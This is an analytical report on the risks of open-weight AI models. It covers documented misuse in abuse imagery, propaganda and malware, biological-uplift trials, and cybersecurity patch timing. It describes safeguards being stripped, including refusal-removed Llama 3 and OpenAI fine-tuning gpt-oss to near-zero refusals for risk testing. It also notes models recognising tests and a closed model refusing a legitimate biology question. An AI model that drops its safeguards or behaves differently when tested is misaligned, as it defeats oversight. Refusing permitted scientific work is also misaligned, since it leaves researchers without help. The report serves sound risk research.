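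Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, and that much of the recent progress comes from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Other people can also apply such techniques to published weights, including techniques invented after the release. A test at release therefore shows roughly the minimum capability that people will get from the same weights two years later, and developers should leave a margin for this.

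Despite these limits, Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including the risk that someone removes the safeguards. This is about as firm as their conclusions get, because their report generally makes no policy recommendations. They also think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. They warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice, and that increases in risk that are each acceptable can compound.

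### The burden on small developers

Much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the developer. If, for example, a thorough programme with outside specialists cost $2 million, that would be 1% of the cost of a $200 million model but twice the cost of a $1 million one. A university or start-up required to test its model might decide not to publish it, and large companies would then face less of the competition that open weights are supposed to bring.

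This is a good objection to testing every model thoroughly, which hardly anyone proposes. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in dangerous fields and ask only for simplified evaluation of those well below it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the developers who would have to run the full evaluation can afford it.

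The exemption should depend on what a model can do, not on its distance from the frontier or the size of its developer. The frontier moves, so a model well behind it in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model today. A rule that requires tests only for the leading models would exempt it, which is the accumulation problem again. As training gets cheaper, small developers will also be able to build models with abilities that only large developers' models have now. A government could pay for small developers' tests or run them itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 after its release.

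Most small developers modify other people's models, and Toh and Jain point out that an evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to its derivatives. But nobody could thoroughly test every derivative of a model as popular as Qwen. The EU's code of practice offers a workable compromise. As Tse and colleagues describe it, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most hobbyists' changes would never meet that threshold. The original developer would still have to consider, before publishing the model, what its most dangerous derivatives might be able to do.

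## What harm has been traced to open models so far?

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is sexual imagery of children, and of adults who did not consent to it. Investigators have also caught propagandists and government hackers using open-weight models, but they have published more such cases involving closed models. This doesn't mean closed models do more harm, because their developers can watch for misuse, while nobody sees what someone does with a private copy of an open-weight model.

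To blame open weights for a harm, an investigator has to show that the harm happened, that someone used an open-weight model to cause it, and that a closed model wouldn't have worked just as well. Few cases meet all three conditions.

| Harm | Did it happen? | Was an open-weight model used? | Did openness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Often, though nobody records the tool for each image | Yes, offenders want tools that nobody monitors |
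| Sexual images of adults without consent | Yes | Often, to judge by the models people share | Partly, since a closed service also made them in bulk |
| Russian fake news sites | Yes, with unclear effects on readers | Yes, Llama 3 | Probably |
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Yes | Yes, Qwen | Probably not |
| Fraud | Yes | Rarely known | Unknown |

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse imagery. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition, 40% more than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). Most showed girls, and most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, but some were under two (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*).

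This count covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out. The IWF's better-known figure of 8,029 for 2025 includes videos.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not in these figures |

The 2024 number for stills is the two-year total of 15,036 in the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* minus the other figures. The 2025 number comes from Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, and the IWF's own total would make it 74 higher. The 40% rise is measured from a low base, because analysts found about a third fewer stills in 2025 than in 2024. Even so, they found nearly as many in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

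These counts depend on where analysts looked and what the public reported to them. The 8,029 items from 2025 came from only 491 reports, or about 16 each, so a few large finds can noticeably change a year's total. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

The evidence tying this imagery to open weights comes largely from offenders' forums, which the analysts read. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for people who make it. Offenders advise one another not to use services that run on a company's servers, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban users who try to use such services. This is unusually good evidence for the third condition, because offenders prefer open models for the property that distinguishes them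 from hosted ones.

They also depend on being able to modify the models. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum. Some imitated identified abuse victims or child actors. Offenders have trained several models on pictures of a woman, now in her twenties, who was abused as a small child. This is one reason the IWF rejects the argument that synthetic images have no victims. A hosted service could refuse such training data, but the developer of an open-weight model has no opportunity to.

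Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) dates the main change to 2021–22, when the first open image generators of the current type let people without technical skills make such imagery. An investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that offenders use Stable Diffusion and Flux, two model families with openly available weights.

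However, nobody can say what share of the 6,310 images came from open models, because the IWF doesn't record which tool made each one. For the same reason, it's unclear how much open models contributed to the rise from 13 videos to 3,443. Several open-weight video generators came out in 2025, and analysts saw offenders take them up immediately, but the IWF says only that these models "may also have contributed" to the rise, along with changes in where its analysts searched. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

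Reports from children about fake sexual images of themselves are even weaker evidence that open models were involved. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of pictures the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many were probably made with "nudifying" apps, which remove clothing from a photo. Neither the app's user nor the victim can usually tell whether the model behind it is open or closed.

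### Models made to imitate real adults

For adults, the best figures count the tools for making images rather than the images themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted downloadable models made to depict real people. By December 2024, the sharing site Civitai had 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found a similar number, with 33,804 models of real people among 221,304 on Civitai, or 15%.

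Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at derivatives of two families of open-weight image models, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, excluded derivatives with very few downloads, and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 imitated real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Models imitating real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives and 29% of the Flux derivatives.

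Most of the models were small add-on files for a general model. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not all the women depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, because the models had received tips worth roughly $1,500 in total on Civitai.

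This is strong evidence that people modified open-weight models on a large scale to imitate women, apparently without asking them, but weaker evidence that the models were used to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, and a downloaded model may have produced thousands of sexual images or none. Only about 0.4% of the celebrity models were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), though 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to avoid the more explicit words. Some still wrote that their models were likely to produce revealing or explicit pictures.

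The timing suggests that open releases themselves made a difference. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Closed generators such as Midjourney also improved during those years, but they filter their output, and users can't attach add-on files to a model they can't download. Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, after the study, although some soon reappeared elsewhere.

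### What a closed image generator did

Closed models can also produce such images in large numbers if the company running them allows it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok, which runs on xAI's servers, posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

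For this estimate, reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 images. It judged about 65% to be sexualised, or roughly 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that 101 images in the sample were sexualised pictures of children, which suggests more than 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

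The Center's 23,000 can't be compared directly with the IWF's 6,310, because IWF analysts check each image against criminal law, and a picture can be sexualised without being criminal. The Center also did not examine users' requests or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. But AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and had a similar result, with 53% showing people in minimal clothing.

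Grok seriously weakens the argument that keeping the weights private prevents this kind of abuse. Its users didn't need to download a model or find an add-on file, and the pictures reached a huge audience. But xAI and X could still restrict the feature after release. X limited it to paying users on 8–9 January and restricted it further on the 14th, although Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux have no comparable way to restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

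Closed services with weak safeguards may pose a greater risk of casual abuse than open models because they are so easy to use. Open weights are more useful to committed offenders, who want privacy and models customized to depict particular victims.

### Fraud, influence campaigns and cybercrime

Cases that meet all three conditions are much harder to find outside sexual imagery. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

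One of the clearest examples involving open weights is CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that the network had set up more than 200 new fake news sites that year, and that its operators generated articles on their own servers using versions of Meta's Llama 3 with refusals removed. Openness probably mattered, because no American company could close their account. It is much less clear whether the articles changed anyone's mind, and the operators could have produced them just as well with a closed model until its provider noticed and cut them off.

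In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government officials. Once installed, it used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents from the computer, then ran them. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers seem to have gained little from Qwen being open. The malware used a copy hosted through Hugging Face, so its requests passed through a company's systems, and the commands were simple enough for almost any model to write.

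A month later, the security company ESET announced it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. It demonstrated what such software could do, but nobody had used it in an attack, so it doesn't belong in a count of harms.

Comparable cases involving closed models are more numerous and more serious. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams and influence campaigns. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. These cases show that attackers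 can make extensive use of closed models before anyone stops them.

Fraud is especially hard to trace. A victim sees a convincing email or hears a familiar voice, neither of which identifies the model. Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get remote jobs at American companies under false identities, but it could do so only because it had their conversations. Casper and colleagues mention research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. In that research, the security company Cato Networks examined chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and another on the closed Grok. The sales show demand for such chatbots but don't connect either model to a particular victim.

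News coverage often describes what criminals could do as though they were already doing it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan of the internet by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys to find out how many exposed computers were running open-weight models, where they were and what they could do. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* explains that hackers could take over these machines and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. This is a real weakness, but exposure alone doesn't show that anyone has committed a crime. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes an April demonstration in which members of the House of Representatives saw models without refusals. One congressman talked about weapons of mass destruction afterwards, but nobody had shown that a criminal had used such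 a model to build one.

### Why known cases can't settle the comparison

The published cases are not a fair sample of all misuse. Two factors determine how many there are for each kind of model:

known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and publishes

Published cases can't show whether open or closed models have done more harm, because nobody knows how much of the misuse of either kind comes to light. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investigators know of 100 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones. If closed developers detect and publish half of the misuse on their services, there were really 200 cases involving closed models. There were 500 involving open models if 2% of their misuse comes to light, but only 50 if 20% does.

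The share of harmful use that gets traced is probably much higher for closed models, because their developers can search their logs and connect suspicious accounts to one another. WNYC notes that it is difficult to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models because they run them on their own machines.

Investigators can still detect misuse of open models from its results. LAMEHUG was discovered because the malware reached its victims and contained its requests to Qwen. Offenders who make abuse imagery discuss their tools where IWF analysts can read the conversations. But these methods mostly catch people who are careless or share what they make. The IWF believes much of the material is on offline devices and encrypted networks, where its analysts can't see it.

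Misuse of closed models is also hard to measure. Outsiders could count the images Grok made only because it posted them publicly. If users had made the same images privately, only xAI could have counted them, and it would have had little reason to publish the number. Closed developers choose which cases to report, and they get better publicity from reporting that they caught a spy than from admitting that they missed fraud for months. Their reports therefore can't be used to estimate total misuse, even on their own services.

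### What each side infers, and what would help

People who favour open release take the short list of serious cases as a sign that open weights have added little harm. Kapoor and colleagues relied partly on this kind of evidence when they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Supporters of open release can also cite Anthropic's cases as proof that criminals manage well with closed models.

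People who favour restrictions reply that the list would be short even if open models did a lot of harm, because nobody is in a position to see it. They take the abuse imagery as an example of what people find when they do look.

A lack of recorded cases is informative only for harms that would have left a record. If an attack using an open-weight model had shut down a country's hospitals, the public would have noticed, and investigators would have tried hard to find out how it was done, so open models probably haven't caused a disaster on that scale so far. But nobody would notice if they had added a few per cent to the world's phishing emails, so the lack of proven fraud cases is very weak evidence that they haven't contributed to fraud. The record also mostly concerns models much weaker than the ones people can download now, such as GLM-5.3.

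The most useful new data would come from people the police catch for other reasons, because the chance of catching them doesn't depend on an AI company's logs. British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, according to a senior National Crime Agency official quoted in the Internet Watch Foundation's March announcement. If officers recorded which AI models they found on seized computers and which hosted services the suspects had used, they could compare open and closed tools within a year. The same method could work for fraud. The sample would miss offenders who are good at avoiding arrest, but it would be far better than a list of cases that companies chose to publish.

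Hotlines could also record which tool probably made each image they assess. AI-generated files sometimes contain the names of the model and add-on files that produced them, although the Internet Watch Foundation warns that people can remove this information. Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop better methods for tracing models and their uses, which might help when the information has been removed.

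Companies that host open-weight models could publish abuse reports like those of closed developers, since they see the same kind of requests. Both kinds of report would be more useful if they gave overall figures, such as the number of accounts banned for fraud per million users, instead of selected stories. To study harm from private copies, researchers could check whether a type of harm rises faster after an important open release than before it, as uploads of celebrity models did after Flux. They would also need figures from before the release, which nobody currently collects for most kinds of fraud.

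## Could open weights help someone carry out a biological attack?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI did not noticeably help beginners finish the kind of work involved in making a biological weapon. But that trial used models from the summer of 2025, and anyone can now download better ones. There is less evidence on open-weight models themselves, most of it from written tests.

### Who the attacker would be

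Developers mostly ask whether a model could help a novice. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. Few people have the skills to make such a weapon, so a model that could teach those skills would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. A government weapons programme already employs specialists and could train or buy its own model, so open weights would probably help it less.

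People with some scientific training may be more worrying than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more from a model because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the scientists, which it couldn't have done if they had been using a downloaded model, but blocking them doesn't show that any of them meant harm.

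OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five general stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model can offer advice at any of them, for example by summarising research or suggesting why an experiment failed. It can't supply materials or do the work by hand. An attacker has to get through every stage, so in the simplest model the probabilities multiply:

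chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The danger of a model's advice depends heavily on barriers that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose an attack has five stages and each succeeds half the time, so the whole attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model's advice raises two of the stages to 80%, the total rises to 8%. But if some other barrier stops 99 out of 100 attempts, the same advice raises the total only from 0.03% to 0.08%. These numbers are invented, and real stages aren't independent, since a skilled person is more likely to succeed at all of them.

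### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a similar model from scratch but could give gpt-oss a lot of extra training.

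The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology questions and on searching the web, because this kind of training had substantially improved earlier OpenAI models' scores on such tests. They compared the result with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

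The table shows the results of OpenAI's own tests. A "strong expert" scored at the 80th percentile of the specialists who took the test.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the five stages | About 20% | Higher | Level with the open models, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong expert | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2, one point above o3 |
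| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% for the expert benchmark, 42% for the median expert | Below both | Slightly above DeepSeek R1, below o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Above the open models, below o3 |

The retrained model was therefore good at written questions about biology but worse than experts at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web.

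OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, and its internal safety group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. On most of the tests, at least one open-weight model already scored as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability people could already download but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI also trained a version for hacking, which performed worse than o3 and couldn't break into any of the simulated networks without help.

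OpenAI filtered out about half of the material in several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model still scored about as well on biology as Wallace and colleagues would have expected without the filtering, based on a similar closed model. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by removing nearly everything on the subject, so OpenAI probably removed too little.

### The outside review and the objections

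OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols, and wrote the test with unpublished protocols because the published ones might have been in the models' training data. It declined to rerun every test with more elaborate software around the model because it expected little gain.

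This review was more serious than most open-weight models get, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, set the threshold and made the final decision. The model was also close to the threshold. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability.

The retrained gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance over other open models if OpenAI had finished testing a little earlier. SecureBio found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open-weight model available. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little.

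In another respect, the comparison was unfavorable to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models and so probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Correcting this would strengthen the case that gpt-oss added little risk, but it would also raise the estimate of the total risk from open models.

The tests also don't show the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and used simple tools, and that further training on biology texts might have achieved more. Nobody tried to use the retrained model, so the tests measured the model's knowledge rather than what someone could accomplish with it. OpenAI's decision was reasonable for August 2025, but it doesn't justify releasing a stronger model.

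### How much AI helps beginners on a computer

By early 2025, models were doing better than many experts on written biology tests. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A beginner with access to o3 might not do as well, since they would have to know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with computer-based biology tasks. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of them closed. The people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only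 the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. Participants also knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Nearly 90% of the study's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from closed models despite the safeguards, so open models would have given them little advantage. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, so that advantage may now be larger.

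### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. The main measure was whether they could complete three tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus.

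Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is well within chance.

There were signs of a smaller effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

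The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters also overestimated how many participants would succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a group of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

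Smaller trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people, which found no benefit from AI, and another with ten, which leaned towards a benefit but was too small to establish one. It also lists a trial in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. These results fit the conclusion that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) draws from the wider literature, that models help a great deal with information, substantially with design, and only slightly and unpredictably with the whole process.

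None of the models in Active Site's trial was open-weight, but the researchers arranged access without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so participants got roughly the help a downloadable model of the same ability would give. One of the models was o3, which did better than the retrained gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's tests. The trial therefore gives OpenAI's decision some support that the company's written tests could not.

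### Why good answers didn't lead to good results

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and struggle to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. People who used the models more did not do better.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND offered another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

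But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. By the new count, only 29 people used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That figure may overstate how manageable the hands-on work was, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger benefit.

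Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also work at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people rely too much on attackers' inexperience for protection. They distinguish routine techniques, learnable in days or weeks, from an expert's judgement about unfamiliar problems, which takes years to develop. Some 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only routine techniques.

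A lone attacker may not have the teachers and colleagues that the students in that competition have. Only 9 of Active Site's 153 participants completed the main tasks in eight weeks, even though most were students, half of them from biological fields, with a fully equipped laboratory. A determined person could take longer than eight weeks. The trial supports the view that skill is a real barrier, but models could increase the risk without removing that barrier completely.

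These results may not offer much reassurance about Kimi K3 or later open-weight models, because the evidence that AI gives beginners little practical help is about a year older than those models.

### Open models trained on DNA

Some biological models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text, and can predict the effect of a mutation or suggest new sequences. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, one of the best-known of these models with public weights. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life.

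Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data. They kept DNA from humans and bacteria, and the viruses that infect bacteria. The model can still help geneticists judge whether a mutation in a human gene causes disease, but it is much less useful to people studying human viruses, including vaccine researchers. Filtering text about dangerous biology involves a similar trade-off, and enough further training could undo either kind of filtering.

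Evo 2 also poses a different kind of risk from a language model, which could enable more people to attempt an attack. Evo 2 doesn't explain laboratory work, and its output is useful only to someone who can interpret and test it, so a model like this is more likely to extend what experts can attempt. We would learn almost nothing about that risk from a test with novices, like Active Site's.

That division may not last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes software that lets a language model plan a project, use other tools and act on their results. Such software can make the model more capable, and can even get it to provide help it would otherwise refuse. If a language model can operate a specialised biological model for someone who doesn't understand it, testing the two models separately will understate the risk. Since users can combine open-weight models however they like,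 a developer can't test every combination before release.

### Whether defence is slower than attack

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that biology may favour attackers. He worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic-causing weapons, using widely available materials. Building a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

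Much of this delay comes after the design stage. Researchers designed Covid-19 vaccines quickly, but then had to test them on thousands of people, manufacture them and distribute them. A better model could shorten the design stage without speeding up the rest much. If a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, while clinical trials and manufacturing hold defenders back, giving both sides the same model helps attackers more.

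This also makes a short delay less valuable. A company can gain a few months by keeping its weights private, which is enough to improve some defences but not to develop and stockpile vaccines against unknown diseases. Supporters of restriction therefore need either a much longer delay than one developer can achieve or defences that can be ready sooner than vaccines.

The main weakness of Amodei's argument is that it assumes knowledge is what attackers lack. Active Site gave its participants materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and most participants still failed. Amodei was writing about future models, so these results don't refute him, but they do show that the asymmetry depends on how much of an attack a model can take over, as well as on biology.

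Companies that make DNA to order can add another barrier by checking whether an order matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This screening works against users of both open and closed models, and companies can improve it after a model is public. In the simple risk model above, screening that stopped nine out of ten attempts would also cut the added risk from AI by nine-tenths.

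However, developers can't take DNA screening for granted as a barrier. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) mentions research that found, and helped fix, weaknesses in screening that AI could exploit. Gounder also counts DNA screening among the gaps in American protection. Better screening would probably reduce the danger more cheaply than restrictions on models, and nobody has to settle the dispute over open weights before introducing it.

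Open models may also speed up medicine, though the evidence is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows how much a model can contribute when competent people carry out its suggestions, but GPT-5 is closed, so the result supports using AI in biology more than it supports publishing weights. It also suggests that tests with novices may miss much of what models can do for trained scientists, including any who mean harm.

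Openness itself helps when closed models refuse legitimate questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a method for preparing patients' samples to identify infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist gave 85% to the best answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, and 75% to the answer from the older Claude Opus 5. The DeepSeek answer cost five cents. This was only one question with one judge, but scientists who meet such refusals have a good reason to want a model that nobody else controls. A closed developer could reduce the problem by verifying scientists and giving them fewer restrictions, but this would exclude some who can't easily prove who they are.

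As in the earlier break-even example, a risk too small for any trial to measure can still cancel these benefits. Active Site's trial also didn't cover how many people would attempt an attack. Its results are a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models were very dangerous, but they can't show that the risk from a new model is small enough to accept.

American law makes the pre-release testing that Amodei wants harder than it needs to be. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that export rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners can apply to sensitive test results. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield's team proposes an exemption for genuine biosecurity testing.

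## Do open weights help attackers or defenders more in computer security?

An open-weight model that finds software flaws helps whoever acts on them first. In 2026 this probably favoured attackers, because AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Defenders could gain more in the long run, since attackers cannot exploit a flaw once it is fixed, but many systems receive fixes late or never.

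### Why the same ability serves both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its makers never intended, such as read private files. Finding one takes the same work whether the person looking wants to fix it or exploit it. After that, a defender has to write a fix, called a patch, test it and get people to install it, while an attacker has to build an exploit and get it to a victim.

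Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how they adopt it and how fast. It also depends on how many machines nobody will repair. Old routers and factory controllers often run for years after their manufacturers stop issuing updates. Their owners gain little from learning about a flaw unless they can disconnect or replace the machine.

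Suppose a closed model finds a flaw for defenders today, and an open-weight model that can find the same flaw comes out t months later. The software's makers release a patch after r months. From then on, half of the remaining systems install it every h months, except for a share s that nobody ever updates. If the patch comes out before the open model does, then:

share unpatched when the open model arrives = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−(t − r) ÷ h)

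Otherwise every system is still exposed. The table uses invented figures, with h set to one month.

| Time to release the patch | Systems never updated | Unpatched after 5 months | Unpatched after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 months | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| 6 months | 10% | 100% | 16% |
| 1 month | 30% | 34% | 30% |

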